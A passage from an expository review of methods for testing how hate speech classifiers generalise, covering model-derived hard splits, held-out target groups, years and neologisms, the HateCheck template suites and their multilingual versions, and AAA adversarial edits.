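|---|---|---|---|
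| BERT-base | 66.0 | 27.1 | 64.8 |
| BERT-medium | 60.2 | 21.6 | 60.8 |
| HateBERT | 66.3 | 21.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa | 64.1 | 29.5 | 65.4 |

The drop depends on fine-tuning the model before clustering. When Züfle clustered the Reddit posts using representations from models not yet fine-tuned on the task, most of the splits were about as easy as a random one, and the hate F1 on the hardest split was still 63%.

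These findings are about encoders (models that turn a text into a representation) released between 2018 and 2021. They don't carry over directly to a current language model that labels posts from a prompt, because it doesn't learn from the training side of the split. For such a model, the test set would only be a collection of difficult posts.

### Poor training data or hard test posts?

Removing a whole region might leave a training set inadequate for learning the task. To check this, Züfle and colleagues tested the Closest-Split models on the 10% of posts they had set aside at the start. The results, in the last column of the table, are close to those for random splits. (The thesis prints identical figures for BERT-base and HateBERT in this column, including standard errors, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.) The models had learned the task as well as usual and failed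 only on the held-out region.

The same figures give some reason to doubt that missing training examples explain the whole failure. BERT-base's accuracy was 68% on random splits and 30% on the held-out posts. If the held-out region contains about a tenth of all posts, it should also contain about a tenth of the independent posts. A model that lost 38 points there for lack of examples should then lose almost 4 points overall on the independent posts. BERT-base lost 1.2 points, while BERT-medium and RoBERTa gained slightly.

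This estimate is rough, because the standard errors reach one point and new posts may not fall into the region in the same proportion. Still, it suggests that many of the held-out posts would also be hard for a model trained on a random split. BERT-base mislabels about a third of HateXplain under a random split, so there are enough hard posts to fill a test set. Its accuracy on validation posts drawn from the training side also rose from 68% to 72%, as one would expect if Closest-Split had moved hard posts into the test set.

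In the second control, splits made with one model were also hard for the others, though somewhat less so. Across all pairs of different models, macro F1 on HateXplain ranged from 26 to 39%, compared with 22 to 30% for models tested on their own splits. A researcher can therefore build one split and compare several models on it.

Test sets from different models overlapped only partly, sharing between 25% and 49% of their posts, compared with about 10% expected by chance. RoBERTa's test sets shared only 18% of their posts when k-means started from different centres, but they were all hard. HateXplain probably has several difficult regions, and each run finds one.

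### What the held-out posts have in common

Züfle and colleagues then looked for a visible property that would predict how hard a split is. They correlated each property of a Closest-Split with the drop in F1 relative to random splits. An asterisk marks correlations that are significant at the 5% level.

| Property of the split | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between training and test | 0.24 | −0.51* |
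| Length of test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Rare words in the test set | 0.13 | 0.44* |
| Under-represented keyword categories | 0.47* | 0.32* |
| Under-represented target groups | – | 0.21 |
| Difference in platform mix | – | 0.05 |

A keyword category counts as under-represented if fewer than half of its occurrences are in the training set. In HateXplain, performance dropped more when the training and test sets shared less vocabulary. In the Reddit data, word overlap had no significant effect, and only under-represented keyword categories did. Under-representation correlated significantly with the drop in both datasets, but the correlations of 0.47 and 0.32 account for only about 22% and 10% of its variation. Züfle and colleagues concluded that no single property explains the difficulty in both datasets.

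Even these modest correlations may be unstable. For the platform mix in HateXplain, the paper reports a correlation of 0.05, while the thesis, which used a somewhat different analysis, reports 0.69. A correlation across splits also doesn't establish a cause, since a region full of Gab posts has its own vocabulary and targets too.

A two-dimensional plot of RoBERTa's representations is more suggestive. Hateful, offensive and harmless posts form three rough areas, and the test set is a mixed pocket between the hateful and harmless ones. F1 is higher for hateful (47%) and harmless posts (38%), whose areas are close to the pocket, than for offensive posts (12%), whose area is farther away. Züfle and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, with decision boundaries fitted too closely to the training posts. But inherently ambiguous posts would also end up in such a pocket.

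### Other splits derived from models

Other researchers have used different signals to find hard test sets. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) proposed choosing the test set that is farthest from the training set by an approximate Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes an algorithm that searches directly for the split on which trained models fail. In one of its examples, a classifier that has learned to associate polar bears with snow fails on polar bears on grass.

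Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable each text is and put the least probable ones in the test set. They didn't test hate speech, but their comparison with human accuracy would be useful for it. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the model ELECTRA-large fell from 91.0% accuracy on random splits to 82.6%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.7% to 83.6%, so a good part of the model's drop may come from sentences that people also find unclear. Researchers could use the individual annotators' votes in HateXplain to estimate how much human accuracy falls on a Closest-Split test set.

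Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on improbable sentences and testing on probable ones, and accuracy rose to 96.7%. They concluded that the original split is hard because it requires generalising to rare text. But accuracy would also rise if probable sentences were simply easier, and they acknowledge that the properties they studied don't fully explain the difficulty.

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library of 31 splitting algorithms, including both of Züfle and colleagues' rules. Larson and Shah tested some of the algorithms on five text classification tasks, none of them hate speech, using a fixed sentence encoder with a simple classifier on top. Holding out whole clusters lowered balanced accuracy, the average recall over the classes, by 4.5 to 13.4 points. These drops are much smaller than those Züfle and colleagues reported, which fits the finding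 that the representations must come from a model that has learned the task.

Larson and Shah found that test data can differ clearly from training data without being harder for the model. In a split of film review sentences, a separate classifier could tell training sentences from test sentences almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), yet the review classifier's accuracy did not change. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which had little effect on the review classifier's errors. They also point out that, with 31 splitting algorithms to choose from, it is easy to pick one that makes a given model look bad, so they recommend reporting the random-split result, the parameters and the random seeds alongside any other result.

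According to splytters' *API reference*, the original paper and its released code differ on how Closest-Split chooses the last individual posts. In the library's version of Closest-Split, the class shares are only approximately equal. Two researchers who both report a "Closest-Split of HateXplain" may therefore have used different test sets, unless they both used one of the two splits that Züfle and colleagues released.

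### A near worst case

Züfle and colleagues designed their splits to approximate the worst case, and they advise against treating the scores as representative of real-world performance. They write that random splits often overestimate that performance and that their own splits probably underestimate it. The same RoBERTa models scored 29.5% on the held-out region and 65.4% on independent, ordinary posts from the same collection. The lower score is therefore unsuitable for forecasting how many hateful posts a classifier will miss on a platform, but researchers could use it to check whether a new training method makes models more robust. Züfle and colleagues had not yet tried this.

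Calabrese and colleagues object that these harder splits come without a clear measure of the distribution shift between training and test. This limits what developers can do about a low score. If a classifier fails on attacks against a group absent from training, they can collect posts about that group. If it fails on a region of a 50-dimensional space that no visible property reliably identifies, they don't know which posts to collect, or whether more posts would help.

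## Holding out target groups, words or time periods

Researchers can instead choose which posts to hold out by a named property, such as the group a post is about, a word it contains or the year it was written. This takes extra annotation, because someone has to record the property for every post, including harmless ones.

### One classifier per target group

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) assembled a separate dataset for each of ten target groups and tested how well a classifier trained on posts about one group worked on posts about the others. The posts came from four English datasets whose annotators had recorded the group under attack: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites. These datasets name groups differently, so one member of the team merged the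 labels by hand, for example combining "Caucasian" with "white people". A post about Chinese women went into both the Asian dataset and the women's dataset.

Each group's hateful posts came in equal numbers from the four sources, so no group is tied to a single platform or set of guidelines. Hateful posts made up 30% of every dataset, which rules out prior shift. Yoder and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times per group. The table gives the average F1 of the hateful class, in percent, for six of the ten groups.

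| Trained on posts about | Black people | Latinx people | Jews | Muslims, Arabs | LGBTQ+ people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78.2 | 48.4 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 23.9 | 28.6 |
| Latinx people | 39.4 | 68.2 | 35.5 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| Jews | 21.2 | 18.3 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
| Muslims, Arabs | 38.6 | 40.8 | 57.3 | 77.0 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22.2 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 72.4 | 29.1 |
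| Women | 48.5 | 36.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 57.3 | 70.1 |

Over all ten groups, the classifiers averaged an F1 of 69 on the group they had trained on and 32 on the others. Flagging every post would score 46, with 30% precision and 100% recall, and only 10 of the 90 cross-group scores beat that. The low scores must come mainly from missed hateful posts. The classifier trained on hate against Jews scored 14.3 on hate against women, so it caught fewer than one in ten of the hateful posts, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. These F1 scores don't show whether a lower threshold would have caught more.

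Transfer was better between groups in the same demographic category. If Muslims and Arabs count under religion, the average is 42 between groups that share a category (race or ethnicity, religion, gender or sexuality) and 28 between groups that don't. Yoder and colleagues also pooled the posts by category. A classifier trained on race and ethnicity scored 73.7 on religion, close to the 76.6 on its own category, but only 41.8 on gender and sexuality. Part of the 73.7 may come from overlap between the datasets, because posts that fitted two categories went into both, and hate against Jews or against "Muslims and Arabs" often fits two.

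Social power predicted transfer less well. A classifier trained on hate against marginalised groups scored 61.3 on hate against dominant groups (such as white people, men and Christians), higher than the 57.9 scored by a classifier trained on hate against those groups. The first had about 169,000 training posts and the second about 8,000, so the difference partly reflects the amount of data. But data size doesn't explain everything, since the classifier trained on hate against men averaged 33 on the other groups with only 1,832 training posts, while the LGBTQ+ classifier averaged 21 with 10,544.

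Two details of the data probably widen the gap between the same-group and cross-group scores. The harmless posts in each dataset either had no recorded target or were about the same group, so a classifier could often tell hateful from harmless posts by whether they contained the group's name, which doesn't help with other groups. Where a source had too few hateful posts about a group, Yoder and colleagues repeated posts to get up to twice as many. If they did this before splitting the data, copies ended up in both the training and test sets and inflated the same-group scores.

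### New groups within a single dataset

Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, avoided the problem with harmless posts by using only HateXplain, whose annotators recorded a target for harmless and offensive posts as well. They kept only posts about exactly one of three categories, because each of the other categories had fewer than 60 hateful posts. They trained a small recurrent network on one category at a time. The scores are macro F1 over HateXplain's three classes, from 0 to 1.

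| Trained on | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The average score falls from 0.483 on the training category to 0.450 on the others, a loss of about three points out of 100, compared with the 37 points Yoder and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures and models, and a network has less room to fall when it starts at 0.483 and guessing would score about 0.33.

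In the last column, the network trained on race classified posts about sexual orientation better (0.50) than the network trained on sexual orientation did (0.42). Ludwig and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, since race had the most posts and sexual orientation the fewest. A cleaner test would give every category the same number of training posts, to separate the effect of the target group from that of the amount of data.

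They also tried to close the gap with unlabelled posts about the new group. Their best method had the network label the posts it was most confident about, then retrained it on them, over several rounds. Compared with a network trained on the same balanced and enlarged labelled data, this raised the average on the new category from 0.475 to 0.498, and on the third category, which was not used in training, to 0.488. More than half of the gain therefore had little to do with learning about the particular group.

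### Holding out a topic by holding out datasets

Many datasets cover a single topic, so researchers can withhold a topic by leaving out its datasets. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, trained models on four datasets about sexism and misogyny and tested them on racism, then did the reverse. At detecting racist tweets in the Waseem dataset, the language model T5 had a macro F1 of 86.8 after training on race datasets and 46.5 after training on the gender ones. About 15% of the tweets in that dataset are racist, so a program that never flagged anything would score about 46.

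The gender-trained model may have been following its labels correctly. Two of its four training datasets record only whether a tweet is misogynous, so a racist tweet about men belongs in their negative class. Bourgeade and colleagues acknowledge that the negative classes are inconsistent. The shift named "racism absent from training" therefore changes the labelling rule as well as the posts.

The name of a topic can also be too coarse. Bourgeade and colleagues trained T5 separately on two datasets that both count as "race", then measured its recall on implicit hate speech, which attacks a group without openly hostile words. The model trained on HatEval's tweets about immigrants caught 70% of the attacks on Muslims, 67% of those on immigrants and 52% of those on Black people. The model trained on Waseem's racist tweets caught 40%, 1% and 2%, respectively. It seems to have learned little about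 groups other than Muslims, so a researcher who withheld "race" by leaving out Waseem would mostly be withholding hate speech against Muslims.

### Large language models

A model that labels posts from a prompt has no hate speech training set from which to remove a group, which is probably one reason held-out-target tests of large language models are scarce. It is easier to swap the group name in a fixed sentence, as *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) does with 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck, or to report scores by group, as Zhang and colleagues did for Llama Guard 3. Neither approach shows whether the model had learned from attacks on a given group.

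Researchers can still withhold a group from whatever they train on top of a language model. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates toxic from benign statements. They used statements from the ToxiGen collection about eight demographic groups, including women, Mexicans and people with physical disabilities. For each group they fitted the sum of a shared direction and a correction specific to that group. Used on its own, the shared direction needs no group label, and they report that it transfers to settings absent from training. The direction is fitted without the held-out group, though the underlying language model was probably trained on a great deal of text about it.

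Leaving out a whole dataset is more common. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on many harmful-content tasks. On a 2018 misogyny dataset, the model scored 59.8 with prompting alone, 78.4 after training on everything except that dataset, and 81.0 after training on everything. The other tasks evidently helped, but the test holds out women as a target only if no other training dataset contains attacks on women. A test can also hold out a style of expression. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) defines a test in which a classifier is trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate, or the reverse. It treats the target group as a separate variable.

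### Posts from successive years

To see whether models keep up with changing language, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, ran 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The posts come from a Singapore dataset of online attacks that records the date of each post. Their time-sensitive macro F1 is the plain average of the yearly scores,

(1/T) Σ F1_t

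where F1_t is the macro F1 for year t and T is the number of years. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old. The table shows the first and last years separately for the two classes.

| Model | Hateful F1, 2017 | Hateful F1, 2022 | Not hateful F1, 2017 | Not hateful F1, 2022 | Time-sensitive macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
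| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older word associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a political insult.

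The last row of the table suggests that much of the change has a simpler cause, a fall in the share of hateful posts (prior shift). FLAN-T5-small scored zero on the hateful class in every year, as a model that labels every post harmless would. The F1 of such a model on the harmless class is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of harmless posts. Solving for p gives about 50% in 2017 and 71% in 2022, so the share of hateful posts must have fallen from about 50% to 29%.

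The smaller share of hateful posts can explain most of GPT-4o's fall in F1 on the hateful class. Half the 2017 posts were hateful, and GPT-4o's two scores for that year correspond to a recall of about 81% and a false alarm rate of about 31%. If both rates had stayed the same while the share of hateful posts fell to 29%, F1 would have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.64. The measured value is 0.60, and changing language may account for the remaining 0.04.

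The test did not withhold the later years either, since every model with a known cutoff date had learned from text up to 2021 or beyond. A proper held-out period requires training on posts before some date and testing on posts after it. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of this kind by Florio and colleagues, in which macro F1 dropped by more than 10 to 15% on posts far in time from the training data.

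### New words and new meanings

The second experiment in *Hatevolution* changes only one word per sentence. Di Bonaventura and colleagues paired each of 341 Reddit sentences with a copy in which a neologism replaced a word with the same part of speech and meaning. The neologisms, such as "long covid" and "doomscrolling", appeared between 2020 and 2023. Three annotators labelled the sentences as hateful or not. Since the meaning stays the same, the label should too.

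They counted how often a model's label changed between the original and the copy (the label flip rate) and how often the model gave a usable answer only to the original, which they call hallucination. Six of the 20 models flipped more than 10% of their labels. GPT-4o flipped 9.4% and Perspective 2.9%. Perspective also had the highest macro F1 on the sentences, 0.71. A low flip rate alone proves little, because a model that gives every sentence the same label never flips. The rate also counts a change from a wrong label to a right one as a failure.

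Most hateful neologisms are harder for a classifier than "doomscrolling", which is new but insults nobody. The experiment therefore tests whether an unfamiliar word distracts the model from the rest of the sentence, but not whether the model recognises a new insult.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the same models on four static benchmarks (HateCheck, HateXplain, the Implicit Hate Corpus and Dynabench) and computed Spearman's rank correlation with each time-sensitive ranking. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

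| Static benchmark | Correlation with the yearly posts | Correlation with the neologism pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | 0.19 |

With only 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the negative signs mean little. But the intervals for the yearly posts rule out a correlation above 0.24, while the static benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.36 on average. A high rank on a static benchmark is a poor guide to performance on the yearly posts, but time may not be the reason. The yearly posts also come from a different dataset with its own guidelines and a focus on Singapore, and averaging over years measures how well a model does overall, not whether its performance changes. Comparing the static rankings with the 2017 and 2022 rankings separately would show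 whether the mismatch grows.

New meanings of old words are harder to withhold than new words. Franzese and colleagues built a lexicon of everyday words, such as "snowflake", that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping their neutral one. They began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and kept those that had both neutral and offensive dictionary definitions and appeared in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. A language model then read the definitions without seeing the word. Two Gemini models judged each remaining word twice, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once in the role of a present-day one. A manual check of the words judged offensive in only one role left 19 words.

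The lexicon is a sample of such words. Two runs of the same Gemini model agreed on only about 20% of the words, so Franzese and colleagues pooled ten runs. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, which they attribute to their newspaper sources, which rarely printed slurs. Reclaimed insults would move the other way.

If a held-out-word test removes every training post containing "snowflake", it removes weather reports as well as insults. Keeping the weather reports is more realistic, because a classifier has usually learned a word's ordinary meaning before it encounters the word as an insult, but this requires labelling the sense of every occurrence.

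### Targets and their usual expressions

The words used in hate speech also vary by target group. Yoder and colleagues used a statistical model to find the words most typical of hate against each group. Many were names for the group, but others reflected stereotypes or referred to its history. Posts against Muslims and Arabs mentioned terrorists and bombs, posts against LGBTQ+ people mentioned bathrooms, and antisemitic posts referred to the Holocaust.

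Sometimes a single word both names the target and expresses the hate. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues, 2025) describes terms on extremist platforms that distort the words "Muslim" or "Islam" by adding something unclean. Antisemitic posts more often use ordinary words such as "control" in a coded sense. A split that withholds Muslims as a target must also withhold the distorted names, because each one refers to that target.

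The problem is milder but still present when the two parts are separate words. The table below gives invented counts for a training set of hateful posts. A blank cell means the combination never occurs.

| Target | "are parasites" | "belong in the kitchen" | "are plotting against us" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 90 | | 10 |
| Women | 2 | 80 | |
| Muslims | 3 | | 70 |

A researcher who holds out posts about immigrants wants to test whether a classifier generalises to a new target group, but the split also cuts the number of comparisons to parasites in the training data from 95 to 5. If the classifier then misses "Immigrants are parasites", it may not have learned that the policy protects immigrants, or it may not have learned that the comparison is dehumanising. The first failure calls for more training posts about immigrants, and the second for more dehumanising comparisons about any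 group.

Let t be the target of a post, e its expression and g the held-out group. Expressions in the training set follow P(e) before the split and P(e | t ≠ g) after it. These distributions are equal only if a post's expression is independent of whether the post targets g. In the table, parasite comparisons make up 37% of the posts before the split and 3% after it.

Two other posts would separate the explanations. "Women are parasites" pairs a familiar target with the nearly lost expression, and "Immigrants belong in the kitchen" pairs the new target with a familiar expression. But the first combination occurs only twice in the invented data, which is too few to estimate an error rate, and the second never occurs. Giving rare posts more weight can't supply a combination that is absent, so someone has to write the missing posts. In TARGET, the benchmark by Calabrese and colleagues, one test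 pairs unseen targets with expressions from the training set and another pairs known targets with unseen expressions.

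## Test suites made from templates and edited posts

Templates make it easy to write posts that pair targets and expressions in combinations missing from collected data. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as "I have no patience for [GROUP]". Filling the gap with seven group names gives seven posts that differ only in their target and, if the policy protects all seven groups, have the same label. A test set made this way is called a template suite.

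### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built the best-known suite by borrowing functional testing from software engineering. This method checks each thing a program should do by running it on a small set of chosen inputs, without looking at its code. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 things a hate speech classifier should get right, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate speech to criticise it, so the team added counter-speech to the list. They then dropped anything that needs context beyond a single English text, and anything on which people disagree about the right label, such as humour, which left 29 tests.

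Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, dehumanising comparisons, hate phrased as a question and hate with misspelt words. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. "I love immigrants", for example, is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Others negate a hateful statement, quote one to condemn it, or attack an unprotected target, as in "Artists are parasites to our society". HateCheck labels that sentence non-hateful because its definition, like the policy in the artists puzzle, does not protect professions.

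Röttger and colleagues made 3,495 HateCheck cases from 460 templates by filling in slurs or the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote another 406 cases one by one. Five trained annotators labelled each case, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed these cases and all others made from the same templates, 173 in total, so that no group had fewer attacks than the rest. Of the remaining 3,728 cases, 2,563 are hateful. The labels are clear because the team left out content that people disagree about, so HateCheck contains few of the borderline posts that moderators have to decide on.

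They tested four systems in late 2020 and early 2021: BERT trained on the Davidson tweets, BERT trained on the Founta tweets, Perspective, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table gives the percentage of cases each labelled correctly.

| Cases | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
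| Harmless: negated hate ("No [GROUP] deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Harmless: counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: abuse of unprotected groups, such as artists | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

A high score on one test means little without the score on the opposite test. SiftNinja got 96.2% of the negated sentences right, but it flagged only 9% of the hateful cases, so it would have passed almost any harmless sentence. The two BERT classifiers seem to have reacted to words such as "die" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They labelled 63.2% and 60.2% of all cases correctly, while a program that flagged everything would have got 68.8%.

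Accuracy also differed by group. BERT trained on Davidson correctly classified 34.9% of the template cases about women, and 69% to 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups. BERT trained on Founta did worst on disabled people, at 37.1%. The two classifiers have the same architecture, so the difference between them most likely comes from their training data.

The test cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. The dehumanisation test has 140 cases, which would fit 20 templates each filled with seven names. If so, a classifier that ignores the name gets all seven versions of a sentence right or all seven wrong. Its score then moves in steps of five percentage points and depends on about 20 independent sentences.

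### HateCheck in other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that the suite has 36,582 cases.

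*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), the most recent extension, adapts the suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English templates, and native speakers corrected or replaced the translations. Local experts consulted each country's legislation to decide which groups to include, so people living with HIV appear as a protected category for the Philippines and Vietnam but not for Indonesia or Thailand. Three native speakers per language then checked 16,415 of the filled-in sentences. A sentence stayed in the suite only if all three agreed with its label and none found it unnatural or dependent on missing context. This left 13,579 sentences, or 83%.

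Translated templates tend to miss slang, so Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 new cases modelled on the checked ones. Native speakers reviewed only 400 of these, so most labels are the ones requested in the prompt, with no native speaker's check. The classifiers they tested had most trouble with slang, and also struggled with implicit hate and counter-speech. It is less certain which language was hardest, since the paper's abstract names Tagalog and the introduction names Vietnamese.

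### Changing only the group

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song used HateCheck to test whether current language models treat the same sentence differently depending on which group it mentions. They kept the 421 templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. Only one expression changes between versions of a template, and the correct label stays the same, as with the neologism pairs in *Hatevolution*.

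Comparing raw error rates between groups would be misleading, because HateCheck has some sentences for only some groups. Wang and Song therefore compared each group with the other six within each template. Let e_tg be 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if it labels it correctly. With T as the set of templates, the excess error for group g is

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th ]

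They calculated it separately for the hateful templates, where an error is a missed attack, and for the harmless ones, where an error is a false alarm.

Suppose a model classifies the seven versions of "I have no patience for [GROUP]", which the suite labels hateful, and wrongly classifies the versions about women and immigrants as not hateful. For women, the error is 1 and the average over the other six groups is 1/6, because the model is also wrong about immigrants. The excess is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, and immigrants get the same value. Each of the other five groups has an error of 0, and the average over the six groups it is compared with is 2/6, so its excess is 0 − 2/6 = −0.33. The seven values add up to zero, as they do for every template. A model that got all seven versions wrong would have an excess of zero for each group, so the formula measures how unevenly a model's errors are spread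 across groups, not how many it makes.

Wang and Song queried the four models, all smaller, cheaper versions from Chinese developers, in September 2026. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful cases and the accuracy on harmless ones. The last column gives the excess misses for women in percentage points, with a 95% interval.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates with mixed verdicts | Excess misses, women |
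|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

All four models do far better on HateCheck than the systems of 2020, but overall accuracy doesn't reliably show how evenly a model treats different groups. MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy but the most consistent verdicts, and DeepSeek has the highest accuracy but the second-largest gap for women. Hy4's miss rate was 2.9 points higher for attacks on immigrants than for attacks on other groups.

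Wang and Song then compared the reasons the models gave. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the attack on women but caught it for other groups. In 22 of these, it called the sentence about women personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. It called disdain for "these women" strong personal dislike, but disdain for "these trans people" hate speech. They sorted the reasons with fixed text patterns, so the count is approximate, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer.

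The swap may change more than the target. "Woman" is an ordinary English word for a person, so "I can't stand women like you" may sound like a quarrel between two people, whereas "trans people like you" mentions a trait only to attack it. That would excuse some of the misses but not all, because Hy4 also failed to flag sweeping statements such as "Women are just so sickening".

Adding HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, did not close the gap. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change is statistically significant, but the intervals also include a reduction of about four points, so the definition may have helped a little. It clearly worsened Hy4's results on immigrants, raising its excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national origin but not immigration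 status, and this omission was Hy4's stated reason for no longer flagging some of the attacks.

False alarms also looked uneven across groups before Wang and Song matched the templates. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups, and these caused 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people. On matched templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval starting just above zero, and most of the other gaps disappeared. GLM handles reclaimed slurs badly, but that is a different fault from treating the same sentence differently when it names another group.

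All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. In 24 of these cases, the sentence insults an individual or an unprotected target, and HateCheck labels it non-hateful. The models apparently count general abuse as hate speech, so these errors come more from a difference in definition than from a failure to understand the sentence.

### Editing the developer's own posts

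HateCheck gives every classifier the same test, whatever its training data. *AAA* (Adversarial Attacks against Abuse; Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) instead builds the test from each developer's own training and test sets. It edits test posts in four ways and measures the share that the classifier labels correctly after each edit.

- To turn an abusive post into a harmless one, it puts the post in quotation marks inside a sentence that mentions it without agreeing. The 317 such frames come from real tweets.
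- To turn a harmless post into an abusive one, it puts an abusive post from the test set in front of it.
- To make a harmless post look abusive, it adds one to five hashtags made from words typical of abusive training posts. For a dataset of sexist and racist tweets compiled by Waseem and colleagues, these included "#girls" and "#blonde". A lexicon of insults filters out words that would change the label.
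- To make an abusive post look harmless, it adds hashtags made from words typical of harmless training posts.

The tool finds the typical words by training a simple model that only counts words and picking the 100 with the most weight for each class. Three annotators checked 100 edited posts for three of the edits. All three annotators agreed with the new label for 94% of the posts with an abusive post in front, 100% of the abusive posts with harmless hashtags, and 87% of the harmless posts with suspicious hashtags. The errors in the last group came from a sexist insult that was missing from the lexicon.

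The AAA score is the geometric mean of the four percentages. The table shows the results for a BERT classifier trained and tested on each of two datasets.

| | Waseem | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Original test posts, micro F1 | 84.4 | 95.8 |
| Abusive post in quotation marks | 35.2 | 4.1 |
| Harmless post with suspicious hashtags | 60.3 | 41.5 |
| Abusive post before a harmless one | 61.9 | 96.9 |
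| Abusive post with harmless hashtags | 51.3 | 95.6 |
| AAA score | 50.9 | 35.5 |

The AAA score is a geometric mean, so one very low value pulls it down sharply, and a classifier can't make up for failing some tests by doing well on others. For Davidson the AAA score is 35.5, while the ordinary average would be 59.5. A program that flags everything gets 0, 0, 100 and 100, so its average is 50 but its AAA score is 0. Random guessing scores about 50.

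A classifier can also do well on the quotation edit by accident. On the Waseem data, the best result (51.9%) came from a simple word-count classifier that had correctly labelled only 54.5% of the abusive posts before the edit. If it had missed the abuse in a post, it could label the quoted version correctly without taking the quotation into account. Calabrese and colleagues describe such successes as a combination of two mistakes.

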